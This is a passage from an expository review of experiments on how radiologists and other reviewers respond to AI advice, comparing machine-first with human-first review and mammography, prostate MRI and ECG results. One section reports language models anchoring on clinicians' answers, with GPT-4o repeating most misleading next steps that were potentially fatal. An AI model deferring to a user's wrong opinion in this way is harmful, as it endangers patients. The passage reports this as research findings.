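The study's design may partly explain the halving. Readers always saw the heatmaps last, after they had already read the same mammograms twice, with at least a month between readings. And if the heatmaps still reflected the software's original output, they would sometimes have conflicted with the altered recommendation and made the reader suspicious. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap will often match the mistake. Pesapane himself warns, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He wants readers to treat it as a prompt to look again.

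*Fool Me Once?* (2024) gives some support to that warning. Explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. Correct explanations led people to agree with wrong answers, and faulty explanations made people perform worse when the answer was right. For example, a box around a real abnormality might make a wrong diagnosis more believable.

Other experiments have found overall gains. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% for those who saw explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best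 when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Good advice that reviewers discount

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a different problem when they varied the information available to professional radiologists. On average, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both can rest on the same features of the image.

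These mistakes can shift the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. In the earlier example, an independent flag from the software raised the probability that the man with the raised PSA had cancer to 80%. If the software instead reacts mostly to the same dark area as the radiologist, and its flag should therefore multiply the odds of 4 to 3 by only 1.5, the correct probability is 67%. A radiologist who treats that flag as independent will be too confident of cancer. Giving the flag too little weight would lower the estimate, but it would make the estimate too low on a scan where the flag really was independent.

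Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, also argued for separate roles in *Beyond Assistance*.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same group of readers. In a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, the AI was right on 73% of breasts and the radiologists on 64%. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, and 28% when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. They followed many wrong suggestions, but they would still have been more accurate if they had followed every suggestion.

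The table applies the earlier test, the ratio of catch rate to false override rate, to three of these experiments.

| Reviewers | Machine's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Mammography*, least experienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Same experiment, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Same experiment, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
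| Johns Hopkins physicians, boxes | 25% | 24% | 7% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Johns Hopkins physicians, typical examples | 25% | 26% | 15% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* | 27% | 28% | 22% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Only the very experienced mammogram readers and the physicians who saw boxes did better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and both margins were small. In the other groups, reviewers rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. If the machine were wrong only 5% of the time, reviewers would need a ratio of 19 to break even, and every ratio in the table is far below that.

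### Effort, attitudes and pay

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because correcting it takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had planted errors in them. The task is closer to checking a billing code against a hospital record than to reading a scan, although the workers were not professionals in the field.

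Half of the workers only had to say whether each figure was right. The others also had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. This extra step made them accept more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for the workers' characteristics. The abstract emphasises the missed errors. If nearly all the machine's answers are right, a step that discourages needless changes could do more good than harm, unless the few errors have serious consequences.

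Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before being invited to the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who viewed it favourably, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. If a hospital's machine is nearly always right, choosing sceptical coders because of this experiment could lead to more errors.

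Half of the workers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 for the task, but they were not clearly more accurate than the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that the workers were already doing their best. The second explanation fits the pattern of errors, since workers caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A coder who doesn't know a coding rule will probably miss violations of it, whatever the pay.

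### How far test sets full of machine errors overstate the problem

Researchers include extra machine errors in test sets because these errors are rare in practice. Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening, 60 have cancer and the software misses 6 of these cancers. At that rate, researchers would have to screen more than 23,000 women to collect the 14 missed cancers in the eye-tracking study.

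A test set loaded with cancers the software missed therefore exaggerates the total harm. If the readers' sensitivity on those 6 missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, they would overlook about 2 more cancers among the 10,000 women. Finding 2 more of the 54 cancers the software marked, a gain of less than 4 percentage points, would make up for this. In the test set of Taib and colleagues, where the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on the other 26. Such gains do occur, as in a study Pesapane describes, published in *Radiology* a week after the eye-tracking paper, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

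It is harder to know whether the 32-point fall would be larger or smaller in a clinic. In the test set, the software had failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases and had correctly left 6 healthy women unmarked, so the absence of a mark was a poor sign of health. In ordinary screening, women left unmarked are nearly always healthy, and readers learn this over months of use. They would have more reason to relax, so the test may understate the fall. The readers in the test also had little experience of using AI. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might not notice if an update to the software or the mammography machine made the software perform worse.

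Beck and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. If reviewers adjust so little to the errors they see, a test loaded with errors may be a fair guide to how they behave elsewhere. But their response to three figures is weak evidence of how they would respond after months of working with the same software.

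The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Taib and colleagues used mammograms that a real program had misread. Working alone, the readers had cleared only 21% of the healthy women whose mammograms the program had falsely marked, so these cases were difficult for people too. Dratsch and Pesapane attached wrong answers to mammograms chosen for their experiments. If those mammograms were easier than the ones real software gets wrong, readers had a better chance of noticing the error than they would in a clinic. The researchers in Milan present their results as a demonstration that wrong advice can sway radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does.

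Some researchers have used a smaller share of wrong AI results. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results, of which 12 (13%) were deliberately wrong, compared with 47% in the eye-tracking study. Only 4 of the 12 were missed abnormalities, so any estimate from that experiment of how often radiologists miss an abnormality when the AI misses it depends heavily on four X-rays.

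## Machine-first against human-first: the direct comparisons

The argument for human-first review is that a reviewer who records an answer before seeing the machine's forms an independent opinion, so many of the machine's errors will show up as disagreements. The reviewer will then look at those cases again and correct the errors. Human-first review should therefore leave fewer errors than showing the reviewer the machine's answer from the start.

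Any of these steps could fail, and experiments that vary the order of human and machine review give some evidence on which ones do. Most of these experiments concern medical diagnosis, a few use members of the public as mock judges, and none involves medical coders or underwriters. They rarely test strict machine-first review, because the comparison group usually sees the case and the machine's answer together.

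### Is the reviewer's first answer independent?

Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings to look for in each. Eleven saw the software's results together with the X-ray (the one-step group). The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the software's results (the two-step group). The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the same X-ray earlier reported it.

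The software gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. A finding that scores 62% probably looks much like one that scores 58%, but only the first is flagged. The one-step group reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. The two-step group reported 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. The two-step radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before any flag appeared, so most of their gap must come from the X-rays themselves. The extra 13 points in the one-step group are a rough measure of how much the flags influenced the radiologists. A regression that used the whole range of scores gave the same difference.

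The software swayed radiologists mostly on minor findings. When it flagged a finding that needed no urgent care, the one-step group reported it 76% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their main results, but it suggests that radiologists look for dangerous conditions whatever the software displays.

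An answer recorded before the radiologist sees the software's flag isn't influenced by it. But its errors aren't necessarily independent of the software's, because a blurred X-ray can mislead both. Radiologists who know that they will see the software's result afterward may also take less care over their first answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because neither group worked without software.

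### Is the machine's answer independent?

The argument also assumes that the reviewer has not influenced the machine. This is a safe assumption for software that analyses only an image, but much less safe for a language model that receives the reviewer's answer along with the case.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour, helped by a customised version of GPT-4. Nearly all of them specialised in internal medicine. One group of 27 saw the software's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their answers first, then pasted them into the software with the case. The software had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers.

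The software did not reliably produce its list of diagnoses independently. The researchers took 29 cases from each group and compared the software's list with the first answers of doctors in the human-first group. The list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%) when the software had received those answers, and in 1 case (3%) when it had gone first and had not seen them. For recommended next steps, such as tests to order, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on the comparison after reading the transcripts, and it covers only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

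The software's output was anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. A doctor who sees all three of their diagnoses on the software's list may feel reassured, even though that list is partly a copy of their own. The remedy is to run the software on the case alone and store its answer before it receives the doctor's. Human-first review allows this, because it only requires that the doctor answer before seeing the software's output.

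GPT-4 was already an old model when the trial enrolled its doctors in December 2024 and January 2025, so the 48% may not apply to current software. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested 21 configurations of language models, including newer models, on 61 published case records, with and without a clinician's opinion. When that opinion left out the true diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

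A good opinion helped every model, by 20.4 points on average, but it contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve simply by copying it. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. Telling three of the newer models that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to bad opinions and kept the benefit of good ones. A hospital would therefore need to test its own model for anchoring, and again after each update.

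### How many of the machine's errors show up as disagreements?

Reviewers who answer first will notice a machine's error only if they have not made the same one. In the veterinary experiment, the software was wrong on 6% of findings and the two-step group on 10%, and their answers differed on 11%. With only two possible answers, present or absent, radiologist and software differ exactly when one of them is wrong. The three figures therefore imply the following split:

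| Who was wrong | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | 7.5% |
| Only the software | 3.5% |
| Both | 2.5% |

About 40% of the software's errors (2.5 of every 6) produced no disagreement. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be nearer 30% or 50%, but it is far above the 10% expected if the errors were independent. The calculation uses the radiologists' final answers, but the radiologists changed so few answers that using their first ones would give almost the same result.

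When the radiologist and the software disagreed, the radiologist was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Answering first seems to help people resist the software's errors. Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where the reference answers were most reliable. When the software was wrong about one of these, the one-step group was right 62% of the time and the two-step group 66%, a difference small enough to be chance.

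Experiments with members of the public have produced similar results. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants from witness statements with help from a fictitious AI. In the first of two experiments, 150 participants each judged three cases. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Some participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, while the others gave their judgement first. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before making their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of food choices, where people coped better with wrong advice about carbohydrates if they had already answered.

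### What do reviewers do when the machine disagrees?

Human-first review helps only if reviewers keep their right answers and change their wrong ones. The two-step radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the software's. In 47 of the 70 they added a finding that the software had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one that it had not flagged. Both switching rates in the formula for human-first review were close to zero, so the group's final error rate was almost the same as that of radiologists working alone. Accepting every answer from the software would have cut the error rate from 10% to 6%.

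When radiologists in the two-step group reported a finding that the software had not flagged, they said they would want a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the one-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates are imprecise because radiologists differed greatly in how often they asked, and some never did. The two-step group also found the software useful on only 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the one-step group, and often spent little time on its results.

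Fogliato and colleagues suggest that changing a finished answer takes effort, because the radiologist has to stop, reopen the case and reconsider a decision that felt settled. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, proposes that late advice invites a direct comparison with the doctor's own judgement, and that a contradiction may threaten the professional identity of senior doctors in particular. Overconfidence could add to both difficulties. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out that it may make the first opinion too firm and then give that opinion too much weight once the AI has responded. Its participants held on to their initial assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, as did professional radiologists in an earlier experiment it uses for comparison.

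Other reviewers revise much more readily. In the trial of written cases, the doctors who answered first raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Fourteen of the 43 never asked the software a question, yet all of them changed something after reading its analysis.

The design of the software may explain much of this. Everett and colleagues required each doctor to say whether they were keeping or revising their answer, whereas the veterinary radiologists could keep theirs by doing nothing. The doctors' software also showed a table with the two opinions side by side and criticisms of each diagnosis. The doctors' answers had several parts, so they could add a test or a piece of evidence without admitting that their main diagnosis was wrong.

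Revising readily does not help when the advice is bad. In the breast-imaging study led by Pesapane, readers without heatmaps gave up a correct first answer for altered advice about a third of the time, roughly as often as they followed altered advice shown before they answered. Answering first seems to have given them little protection.

### Which order was more accurate?

The overall results do not favour human-first review. The one-step veterinary group was right on 91% of findings and the two-step group on 90%, a difference too small for an experiment of that size to detect. The software alone was right on 94%.

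Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, reported a clearer advantage for showing the AI's answer first. In one of their two experiments, twelve Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, the advice appeared on the same page as the images, and for the other half, it appeared only after the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis. Half of the scans in each arrangement also came with a heatmap. Across all the scans, accuracy was higher when the advice appeared from the start, and the difference was statistically significant.

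The AI-first advantage came entirely from the scans with heatmaps. Averaged over the 12 radiologists, accuracy without heatmaps was about 84% when the AI's answer was shown at once and 85% human-first. With heatmaps, it was 85% and 78%. That 78% is slightly below the 80% the radiologists averaged across all human-first scans before seeing any advice. Perhaps seeing a heatmap late leads radiologists to abandon correct answers. The human-first scans with heatmaps may also have been harder to begin with, but the paper doesn't report a separate unaided score for them, so this can't be checked. For a radiology department that displays marks or scores without heatmaps, the knee experiment is evidence that order makes little difference.

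The effect was much larger in the other experiment. Forty-four cardiology residents and specialists in Siena interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), chosen for their complexity. The simulated AI was right on 14 of the 20. Working alone, novices were right 45% of the time and experts 66%. Seeing the AI's diagnosis after making their own raised these figures only to 63% and 68%. In the group that saw the AI's diagnosis together with the ECG, novices were right 83% of the time and experts 82%.

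That group did more than defer to the AI, since accepting every answer would have given 70%. To reach 82%, readers had to correct at least 40% of the AI's errors, and more if they also rejected any right answers. Cabitza and colleagues conjecture that people who see the AI's answer first may treat it as something to test, or even compete with, while those who answer first defend their own. Different people took part in each arm, and those who saw the AI's answer from the start never recorded an unaided diagnosis, so nobody can check whether they were already better at reading ECGs. But the researchers balanced the groups for experience, which makes a gap of 14 to 20 points hard to attribute to skill alone.

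Despite these results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first review when a hospital introduces new software and at regular intervals afterwards. Human-first review records the readers' unaided answers, which AI-first review does not, so the hospital can check whether readers are losing skill or becoming dependent on the software.

The trial of written cases comes closest to strict machine-first review, and it found no clear difference between the two orders. Two doctors marked each answer out of 19 points for its diagnoses, evidence and next steps, without knowing which group it came from. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own averaged 82%. The human-first doctors had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer. The machine-first average was 9.9 points above that baseline (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and the human-first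 doctors' final average was 6.8 points above it (4.0 to 9.6).

After adjustment for differences between cases and doctors, the gap between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of the software going first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. That range includes a small advantage for human-first review and a fairly large one for machine-first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The software alone averaged 87%. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

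*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result from an experiment in which physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it together with the clinical information, and then those who received no advice. As the argument for human-first review predicts, the physicians who answered first processed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

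| Experiment | Reviewers and task | Machine alone | Machine's answer shown first or with the case | Human-first | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists, dog X-rays | 94% | 91% | 90% | Accepted 38% when shown with the case, 34% human-first (most reliable findings only) |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee | 12 radiologists, MRI scans | 80% | 84%; 85% with heatmaps | 85%; 78% with heatmaps | No comparison between orders |
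| Cabitza and colleagues, heart | 44 residents and specialists, ECGs | 70% | Novices 83%, experts 82% | Novices 63%, experts 68% | No comparison between orders |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors, written cases | 87% | 85% | 82% | No comparison between orders |
| *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* | Physicians, diagnosis | No figure | Less accurate | More accurate | Human-first physicians better at telling right from wrong advice |
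| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 members of the public, criminal cases | Right in 2 of 3 cases | Less accurate when the AI was wrong | More accurate when the AI was wrong | More harm when seen first |

### Why the results conflict

Showing the machine's answer early seems to make people follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. If so, the better order depends on how often the machine is right. The veterinary experiment allows a rough comparison of the gains and losses. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the two-step group caught 66% of the software's errors, against 62% in the one-step group, a gain of 4 points. But the two-step group also overrode 6% of the software's correct answers, against 4% in the one-step group, a loss of 2 points.

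Suppose the software is wrong on 6% of findings, as it was overall. Out of 1,000 findings, the two-step group would correct 2 or 3 more of the software's 60 errors, but it would also wrongly override about 19 more of the 940 right answers. At these rates, answering first would reduce total errors only if the software were wrong more than a third of the time. The rates are too uncertain for the exact threshold to mean much, but they show how a group can be better at resisting bad advice and still make more mistakes.

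The AI's accuracy relative to the reader's fits part of the pattern. The AI was much more accurate than the unaided doctors in the trial of written cases and the novices reading ECGs, and both groups did at least as well when they saw its answer first as when they saw it second. In the knee experiment, the AI and the radiologists were about equally accurate, and without heatmaps the order hardly mattered. The ECG experts' results are harder to explain, because they were nearly as accurate as the AI, yet gained 16 points from seeing its answer first and only 2 from seeing it second.

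The share of wrong advice also differs widely. Agudo and colleagues made their AI wrong in one case out of three, and their evidence for answering first comes from those cases. The witness statements in their first experiment pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, so a participant who ignored the AI would usually have been right. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 20 cases has far fewer chances to benefit from ignoring it. The choice of participants may matter too, although studies of lay people do not all agree. Agudo and colleagues cite one on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, in which people who answered first were the most accurate. Fogliato and colleagues cite another, also led by Fogliato, that found no difference between the orders.

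The effort needed to revise an answer could explain why physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* benefited from late advice while the veterinary radiologists ignored it. The physicians had to think aloud, which may have kept them engaged with the case after their first diagnosis. The radiologists had already answered 33 questions about an X-ray when the software's results appeared, and could move on to the next one without explaining anything. Answering first didn't slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Requiring them to justify each disagreement might have produced more corrections, but would probably have taken longer.

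Finally, the answer depends on what the researchers measure. The one-step veterinary group agreed with the software on 91% of findings and the two-step group on 89%. The difference is evidence of influence, but the software was more accurate than either group, so more influence need not mean more errors. The one-step radiologists also agreed more with one another. That would help a department that wants consistent reports, but readers who follow the same software can also make the same errors.

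In the trial of written cases, order made almost no difference to the marks for evidence. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, doctors who saw the software's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. The software's anchoring on the doctors' answers may also have contributed to the gap. When doctors answered first, their answers influenced the software's advice, so it probably contained fewer ideas that they had missed. Human-first review might have done better if the software had analysed each case before receiving the doctor's answer.

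## MRI reading: second reader, simultaneous aid or filter

Only one of the studies that directly compared software-first with radiologist-first reading used MRI. This was the knee experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, which found almost no difference between the two orders when the software showed no heatmap. Most MRI studies compare reading with and without software, and test only one arrangement. A gain in one arrangement doesn't show that there would be a gain in another, so it matters when the radiologists in each study saw the software's answer.

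### Three places for software on a worklist

When the man with the raised PSA leaves the scanner, his images go to the hospital's archive and his examination joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a report. Software can analyse the images before any radiologist opens them. The department decides when the software's result becomes visible and what that result can change.

If the software is a *second reader*, the department hides its result until the radiologist has answered. For *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues built a version of this for prostate MRI. The radiologist looks at three series of images, outlines any suspicious area or clicks "No Cancer", and rates their confidence. The screen then shows whether the software found cancer and outlines any suspected tumour, and the radiologist keeps or changes the answer.

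When AI is used as a *simultaneous aid*, its result is available as soon as the radiologist opens the scan. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) used this kind of display in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. One window showed a map of suspicious areas laid over the images, and the software gave the whole scan a score from 1 to 10. The radiologist still marked and scored each suspicious area.

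A *filter* acts before the radiologist opens the scan. It can move the scan up the queue, reduce the number of radiologists who read it, or clear it without any radiologist reading it.

A filter can also come after the radiologist. *AI-assisted prostate cancer detection and localisation on biparametric MR by classifying radiologist-positives* (2024) describes software that re-examines only the scans a radiologist has called positive. On existing scans from more than 800 patients in Los Angeles, it raised specificity from 36.3% to 44.1% with sensitivity held at 80%. That would be about 8 fewer false alarms for every 100 men without significant cancer. Software used this way can't find a tumour the radiologist missed, and it can overturn a correct diagnosis by wrongly classifying a cancer as negative.

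### What regulators have authorised

The FDA has authorised MRI software both as a second reader and as a simultaneous aid. QuantX, the breast MRI program from 2017, was authorised as a second reader. In 2024 the FDA cleared icobrain aria, which looks for side effects of Alzheimer's drugs on brain MRI, as a "concurrent reading aid", according to the clearance record reproduced in Innolitics' *icobrain aria*. According to the same record, nobody should base decisions about a patient's care solely on the program's analysis.

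A concurrent reading aid need not be machine-first, so the clearance leaves the order to the department or the individual radiologist.

Clearing MRI scans without a radiologist is further from routine use. The FDA's guidance discusses such a program as an example, but Twilt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a lack of prospective evidence, ethical concerns and regulatory obstacles were holding back widespread adoption of stand-alone systems for prostate MRI. They suggested starting with groups of patients for whom the software's confidence is high, and keeping radiologists and other specialists involved before any biopsy decision.

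### Prostate MRI with the software's answer on screen

The largest of the prostate experiments, by Twilt and colleagues, tested simultaneous reading with 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. Their sensitivity and specificity without the software were given earlier. The 360 examinations came from men with suspected prostate cancer, 122 of whom had significant cancer. Each reader assessed 60 examinations twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the examinations came with the software's output in the first session and the other half in the second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

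With the software on screen, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Across the 360 men, this came to about 3 more cancers found and 10 fewer false alarms. Of the men whom readers cleared with a score of 1 or 2, 3% had significant cancer, compared with 6% without the software.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen man with significant cancer than to a randomly chosen man without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers averaged 0.882 alone and 0.916 with the software, while the software alone reached 0.947. Less experienced readers gained about three times as much as experts.

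The experiment shows that readers do better with this software on screen than without it. No group gave its own answer before seeing the software's output, so the experiment does not show whether using the software as a second reader would help more or less. The conditions also favoured the software, since only one of the four hospitals that supplied the scans was new to it.

With the software, readers changed 9% of their assessments from positive to negative and 8% from negative to positive. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the software, because radiologists don't always give the same scan the same score twice. The experiment did not measure how often these readers would have changed their assessments if they had reread the scans without help after four weeks.

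Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, also kept the readings with and without software at least four weeks apart. Two novices and two experienced readers assessed scans from 646 men. When a score of 3 or more counted as positive, the novices' sensitivity for any prostate cancer rose from 71% to 79% and their specificity from 46% to 58%. The experienced readers' gains in sensitivity were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Readers rarely gave up a correct judgement to match a wrong answer from the software, and more often corrected a wrong judgement of their own.

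### Prostate MRI when the radiologist answers first

Human-first studies have found smaller gains. In one, by Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), six readers each interpreted the scan alone and then immediately read it again with a commercial Siemens program approved for sale in Europe. The software was therefore a second reader in practice, although the paper's title, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, describes its use as concurrent.

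The readers changed their scores in only 35 of 600 readings, and more than half of those changes came from the two residents (doctors in training). The average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.87, which could easily be due to chance. Specificity stayed at 73% and sensitivity fell from 89% to 87%.

The direction of the changes explains why the readers did not improve. After seeing the software's output, they downgraded 15 readings, 5 of which were of men with significant cancer. They raised 8 readings from a score of 2, only 1 of which was of a man with significant cancer. So 11 of the 23 changes were right and 12 were wrong. With so few changes, this could be chance, but the readers clearly did not treat the software's output as a reason to rethink most cases.

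Ponsiglione and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same Siemens software, with a break between reading sessions, in which agreement between readers improved. Readers who see the software's output straight away can leave their first score as it is instead of scoring the scan again, as they must when they return to it weeks later. The two studies also used different versions of PI-RADS and different reference standards, so the break may not be the reason.

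Chen and colleagues recorded human-first review in enough detail to follow each step. In their first study, eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy each read 75 prostate scans, of which 23 showed significant cancer confirmed by biopsy. The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time before seeing the software's answer and 66.2% afterwards. The software alone was right 69.3% of the time.

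The radiologists' first answers conflicted with the software's in 181 of 600 readings. The software was right in 109 of these and the radiologist in 72. The radiologists switched in 37, correcting 29 errors and creating 8. In the human-first formula's terms, they switched in 27% of the cases where switching would have helped and 11% of those where it would have hurt. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time. They therefore did not meet one of the two conditions that Campagner and colleagues set for human and machine together to outperform either alone.

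Radiologists differed greatly in how often they changed their reading after disagreeing with the software. One disagreed on only 8 scans and changed the reading on 6 of them, while another disagreed on 23 and changed the reading on 2.

Even a radiologist who resolved every disagreement correctly would have missed most of the software's errors. The counts imply that the software gave 184 wrong answers across the 600 readings, and that the radiologist had independently given the same wrong answer in 112 of them, or 61%. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 37%. It is also far higher than the roughly 40% in the veterinary experiment. Radiologists and software seem to misread many of the same prostate scans, which weakens the main argument for asking the radiologist first.

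### The same radiologists in both orders

At least 30 days later, the same eight radiologists read 100 scans with the software's answer visible from the start. Half of the scans were new and half came from the first study. Before starting, each radiologist saw a summary of their accuracy in the first study, with and without the software's help, next to the software's own accuracy. They also had to answer a question about the figures to show that they had read them.

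The 50 repeated scans allow the closest comparison. The radiologists had been right on 62.5% of them working alone. They were right on 65.7% when they answered first and then saw the software's answer, and on 64.7% when they saw its answer from the start. The software alone was right on 70%. Neither order was clearly better.

The median time per scan was 145 seconds in the human-first study and 116 seconds in the machine-first study, so showing the software's answer from the start saved about half a minute. The radiologists had taken 123 seconds when working alone.

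This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the machine-first study always came second, the radiologists had seen half of the scans before, and they had received feedback in between. The feedback should have encouraged them to follow the software more, but their final agreement with it rose only from 76% of scans in the first study to 78% in the second. They rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, although it had outperformed every one of them working alone. In written comments, they complained of false alarms, poor results in the inner part of the prostate and trouble with low-quality images, which may explain some of their distrust.

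The published counts show what happened to each kind of answer from the software. The two columns use different sets of scans, with 50 scans in common.

| What the radiologists did with the software's answer | Human-first, 75 scans | Machine-first, 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Found a cancer that it had missed | 16 of 32 (50%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Dismissed one of its false alarms | 48 of 152 (32%) | 46 of 160 (29%) |
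| Rejected a cancer that it had correctly found | 20 of 152 (13%) | 26 of 224 (12%) |
| Raised a false alarm on a scan that it had correctly cleared | 63 of 264 (24%) | 86 of 384 (22%) |

Overall, the radiologists caught 35% of the software's errors when they read the scan first and 32% when they saw the software's answer first. They wrongly changed 20% and 18% of its correct answers, respectively. They were slightly less likely to change an answer they had seen first, whether it was right or wrong, but any effect of the order is small compared with the confounding factors.

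In both orders, the radiologists were more willing to add a suspicion of cancer than to remove one. In the second study, they caught a larger share of the software's missed cancers than of its false alarms. Chen and colleagues say that radiologists caught the false alarms better, which is true of the raw counts, 46 against 15, but the software raised five times as many false alarms as it missed cancers. The figures for missed cancers are fragile, however, because the 32 in each column come from only four scans, each read by eight people.

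Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' final answers by majority vote. In the human-first study, the vote was right on 55 of 75 scans and the software on 52. In the machine-first study, the vote was right on 75 of 100 and the software on 76. Perhaps radiologists who answer first make more varied mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. The evidence for this is thin, because the vote beat the software by only three scans. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but their test drew samples of 400 from results on 75 scans, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Even if the advantage is real, few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every scan.

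### Aneurysms: starting from the software's marks

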